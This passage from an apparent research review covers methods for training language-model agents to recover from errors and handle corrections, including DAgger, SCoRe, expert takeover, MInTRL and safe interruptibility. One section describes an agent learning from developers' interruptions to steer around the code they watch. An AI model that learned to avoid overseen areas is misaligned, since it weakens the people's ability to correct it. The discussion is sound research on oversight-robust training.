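Ferenc Huszár argued later that year that the method trains models toward the wrong result. Suppose half of the training texts say "good morning" and half say "thank you", and the model always reads its own first word instead of the text's. When the model has written "good", the original text is "thank you" half of the time, so the model is trained to predict "you". It therefore scores best in training if it follows "good" with "you" as often as with "morning". More data would not fix this, so statisticians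 would call the objective inconsistent. DAgger avoids this problem because its expert responds to what the learner actually did.

On-policy distillation, a newer method, uses a stronger model, called the teacher, as the expert. The student model writes, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next word at each point in the student's text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the idea to DAgger and warn that even a capable teacher can mislead after a student's mistake. DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who can recover from the learner's errors, and a teacher model given a student's muddled history may not be able to do so.

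### Copying corrections of mistakes the model no longer makes

A simpler approach is to train a model to imitate transcripts in which a model corrects itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. The model answered each mathematics problem, was asked to correct any error, and answered again. One training set, called STaR, kept only the transcripts in which a wrong answer became right. Another, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. Each set also had a version with added examples in which both answers were right. All figures are percentages of all problems.

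| Training data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong became right | Right became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer changed in every STaR transcript, and the model trained on them changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of this harm, but the model then fixed only about half as many wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, adding such examples produced a model that never changed a right answer to a wrong one but never fixed a wrong answer either.

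Kumar and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the model got better at correcting first answers that the original model had written but worse at correcting its own. Training had changed which errors the model made, while the transcripts still showed how to correct the old ones.

Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. The first stage rewards the model's second answer and penalizes first answers that stray from the original model's. Without this penalty, the model tends to improve its first answer and then leave it unchanged. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improving from the first to the second. In one example, the trained model was asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied to get 192 and incorrectly gave a remainder of 1. On the second try, it replaced the 8 with 1, the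 remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and correctly got 3.

SCoRe improved the effect of a second attempt by 15.6 percentage points in mathematics and 9.1 in coding. Second attempts had lowered the original model's mathematics score by 11.2 points. After training, they raised the score by about 4.4, so most of the improvement in mathematics came from undoing the earlier harm. The model practised with one fixed request, which said that there might be an error, and a developer's remark to a working agent may differ from it.

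### Letting an expert finish the student's run

A stronger model can take over from an agent partway through a run. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let a student model start repairing a program and switched to an expert model at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert then worked to the end without being told that another model had written the earlier steps. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert found it, then wrote and tested a repair.

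Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed the project's tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part of each run. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on 961 of these runs plus 2,000 complete expert runs. It solved 36.0% when trained on 3,000 complete expert runs, and 31.2% before this training. The four-point gain over training on complete expert runs alone amounts to 20 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues saw scores vary by at least that much across ten repeats of a single agent, so the experiment needs repeating.

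Leaving out the student's own steps mattered more. When the student also trained on them, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, even though every run had succeeded. A rescued run contains both the mistake and the repair, and a model that copies the whole run practises both. A smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, did equally well with or without those steps. About 3.6% of the larger student's training runs passed the tests despite long repetitive stretches, and keeping these runs lowered its score to 36.4%.

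The study also gives direct evidence that an agent's history drifts away from an expert's. Lauffer and colleagues converted the histories of 50 runs per model on ten tasks into lists of numbers representing their content, then compared the students' histories with the expert's turn by turn. The difference grew sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and more slowly after that, even though the students had trained on that expert's runs, whereas two sets of the expert's own runs stayed close together. Some of this drift may be harmless, since an agent can reach a working repair in an unusual way.

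*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared several options for how long the expert should stay in control, using the same 12,180 practice runs and a model small enough for a phone. The table shows accuracy on multi-turn tasks in BFCL, a test of tool use. The last column gives the amount of text the student learned to predict.

| What the teacher supplied | Accuracy | Tokens learned from, millions |
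|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 14.25% | – |
| Its own probabilities at every token the student wrote | 19.00% | 35.0 |
| One corrected turn at each point | 24.88% | 19.6 |
| The whole rest of the run | 30.75% | 14.8 |
| The rest of the run, successful endings only | 16.50% | 3.9 |

The token-level method also used a different training loss, so the gap between 19.00% and 24.88% may not come only from the length of the correction. Comparing single corrected turns with runs the teacher finished is cleaner. The single corrected turns were never executed, so the student's training data didn't include their results. When the teacher finished the run, the data also included the tool's response and what the teacher did with it. Training on the finished runs worked better with less text, so the amount of text cannot explain the advantage.

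Training on finished runs also reduced the repetition of failed actions, a habit that makes agents hard to correct, from 74% to 8%. Tool errors fell from 7.63% to 0.99% of the steps that used a tool. Zhao and colleagues do not name the baseline model for this comparison. Still, these figures suggest that training can weaken the tendency to repeat failed calls, which Gumaan measured. Training hardly helped on tasks where a tool the agent needed was missing. Accuracy on these tasks was 16.0% at the start, 19.5% after training on single turns and 17.0% after training on finished runs.

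The poor result from training only on successful endings is surprising, since Lauffer and colleagues also kept only successes. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the hardest situations, because only 37.2% of the teacher's endings passed the check. But the filter also reduced the training text to about a quarter of its original amount, which could explain the result too. Training on an equally small random sample of unfiltered endings would separate the two explanations.

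### Taking turns with the expert

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a method closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, they randomly picked the student or the teacher to act, and they picked the student more often as training went on. They compared this with letting the teacher finish the run. Both methods recorded the teacher's choice at every turn, even when the student acted, so the data had none of the gaps that HG-DAgger leaves. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

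| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Token-level guidance on the student's runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher take turns at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Taking turns did best for both students, though its lead over finished runs is only 12 or 13 tasks out of 466. It may also have an advantage that these scores don't measure, because after the teacher acts once, the student has to continue from a history that contains someone else's step, much as an agent does after a correction. A student that only watches the teacher finish doesn't practice this.

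Training on more clean examples was not a substitute for that practice. Li and colleagues measured how far the 4B student's probabilities were from the teacher's on histories the student had produced. As the student trained on a larger number of complete teacher runs, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. When the student trained on either kind of mixed run, the distance stayed near 0.10.

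### Short corrections during reinforcement learning

An expert can also step in briefly while a model learns from rewards. In *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a solution in chunks, and a judge model reviews up to four of them. If the judge finds a wrong step, the program deletes everything from that step on, the judge writes at most 64 tokens, and the model continues. The reward depends only on the final answer. Chen and colleagues compare this reward with the average for uncorrected runs on the same problem, and they stop the corrections after an early phase of training.

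A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way scored 35.5% on competition mathematics, compared with 17.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.0% with the best competing method. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 55.7%, barely above the best competing method's 55.4% but well above the judge's own 43.1%. As training went on, corrected runs lost their reward advantage over uncorrected ones, so the models came to depend less on the corrections.

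The models did best when the judge wrote roughly 2% to 4% of the text. When it wrote much more than that, they did worse than with no correction. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified calculation. If the model would have written each corrected word itself with a probability of at least ν, then N corrections can produce successful runs up to (1/ν)^N times rarer than those the model would normally find. With ν = 1/10, two corrections can produce runs up to 100 times rarer, and three up to 1,000 times rarer. If the model cannot learn from runs more than 100 times rarer than its usual ones, a third correction may be too many.

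This fits the idea that text unlike the model's own is harder to learn from. A stronger judge from another model family did not consistently improve results either, and Chen and colleagues suggest this was because its wording was less natural for the student. Poor corrections could also explain part of the harm from frequent intervention. The tasks involved no tools, so deleting a wrong step undid it completely.

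A trainer can also create practice at recovery without any outside correction. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents RAIL, a program that learns where in a run to start extra attempts by the same model, how many to start and how random to make them. It looks for points where the attempts end differently. When two of four attempts succeed, the rewards have a variance of 0.25 and comparing the attempts shows which actions helped, whereas a comparison of four failures teaches the model nothing. Zhang and colleagues call the potential gain in variance at a point its *recoverability*, although it measures how much there is to learn there, not how little harm a mistake there does. On operating-system and database tasks, RAIL had higher success rates than the methods they compared it with, using a similar number of attempts or fewer.

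### What a learner picks up from being interrupted

An agent that keeps learning while people oversee it can draw the wrong lesson from their interruptions. Suppose the developer regularly stops the calendar agent when it opens the code that saves dates, because mistakes there are serious. Runs that lead to this code then tend to end badly, and the agent may learn to avoid it even when the fault is there. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learning methods avoid this bias. They call a learner safely interruptible if it still eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted.

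The answer depends on how a method values the next situation. Two standard methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After a reward R and a move to situation s′, they adjust the estimate towards

Q-learning: R + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all possible next actions a′

Sarsa: R + γ · Q(s′, a′), for the next action a′ that actually occurred

where γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the best action in the saving code is worth 10, but the developer forces a stop worth 2 in 90% of cases. With R = 0 and γ = 1, Q-learning values the step that leads there at 10. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, and would prefer an alternative worth 5. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided that the interruptions leave the agent enough chances to keep trying every action. Sarsa becomes so if it uses the action the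 agent would have chosen without the interruption.

Language-model agents usually learn by neither method. Reinforcement learning often scores a whole run and makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If interrupted runs score low, training could discourage the actions that came before the interruption, as in Sarsa. If a run succeeds only because someone stepped in, training could reward the mistake along with the repair. MInTRL removes the wrong step before it scores the run, and Lauffer and colleagues do not train on the student's part, so both avoid rewarding the mistake.

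### Practising with mistaken corrections

Training an agent specifically to handle correction requires runs that include corrections, such as the messages in *Apodex 1.1* or the critiques in *RIPPLE*. Such training can go wrong if every correction is right. For example, in the STaR results, a model became more likely to abandon right answers after training in which every change of answer was successful.

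A hypothetical example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and corrections rescue 30% of the failing runs and spoil 10% of the sound ones. By the break-even formula, correction raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. If training makes the agent more obedient, so that corrections rescue 50% and spoil 30%, correction lowers the success rate by 6 points, even though it rescues more failing runs than before.

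To train the calendar agent for both cases, a developer could save runs just before a remark and continue each one under different conditions. In some, the remark correctly challenges a wrong diagnosis, and the agent should change course. In others, the remark wrongly disputes a correct diagnosis, and the agent should run a test, report the result and keep its repair. The developer should keep some tasks and wordings out of training, then measure recovery and disruption on them against uncorrected repeats. This would show whether the agent had learned to judge corrections or only to obey the remarks it had practised with.
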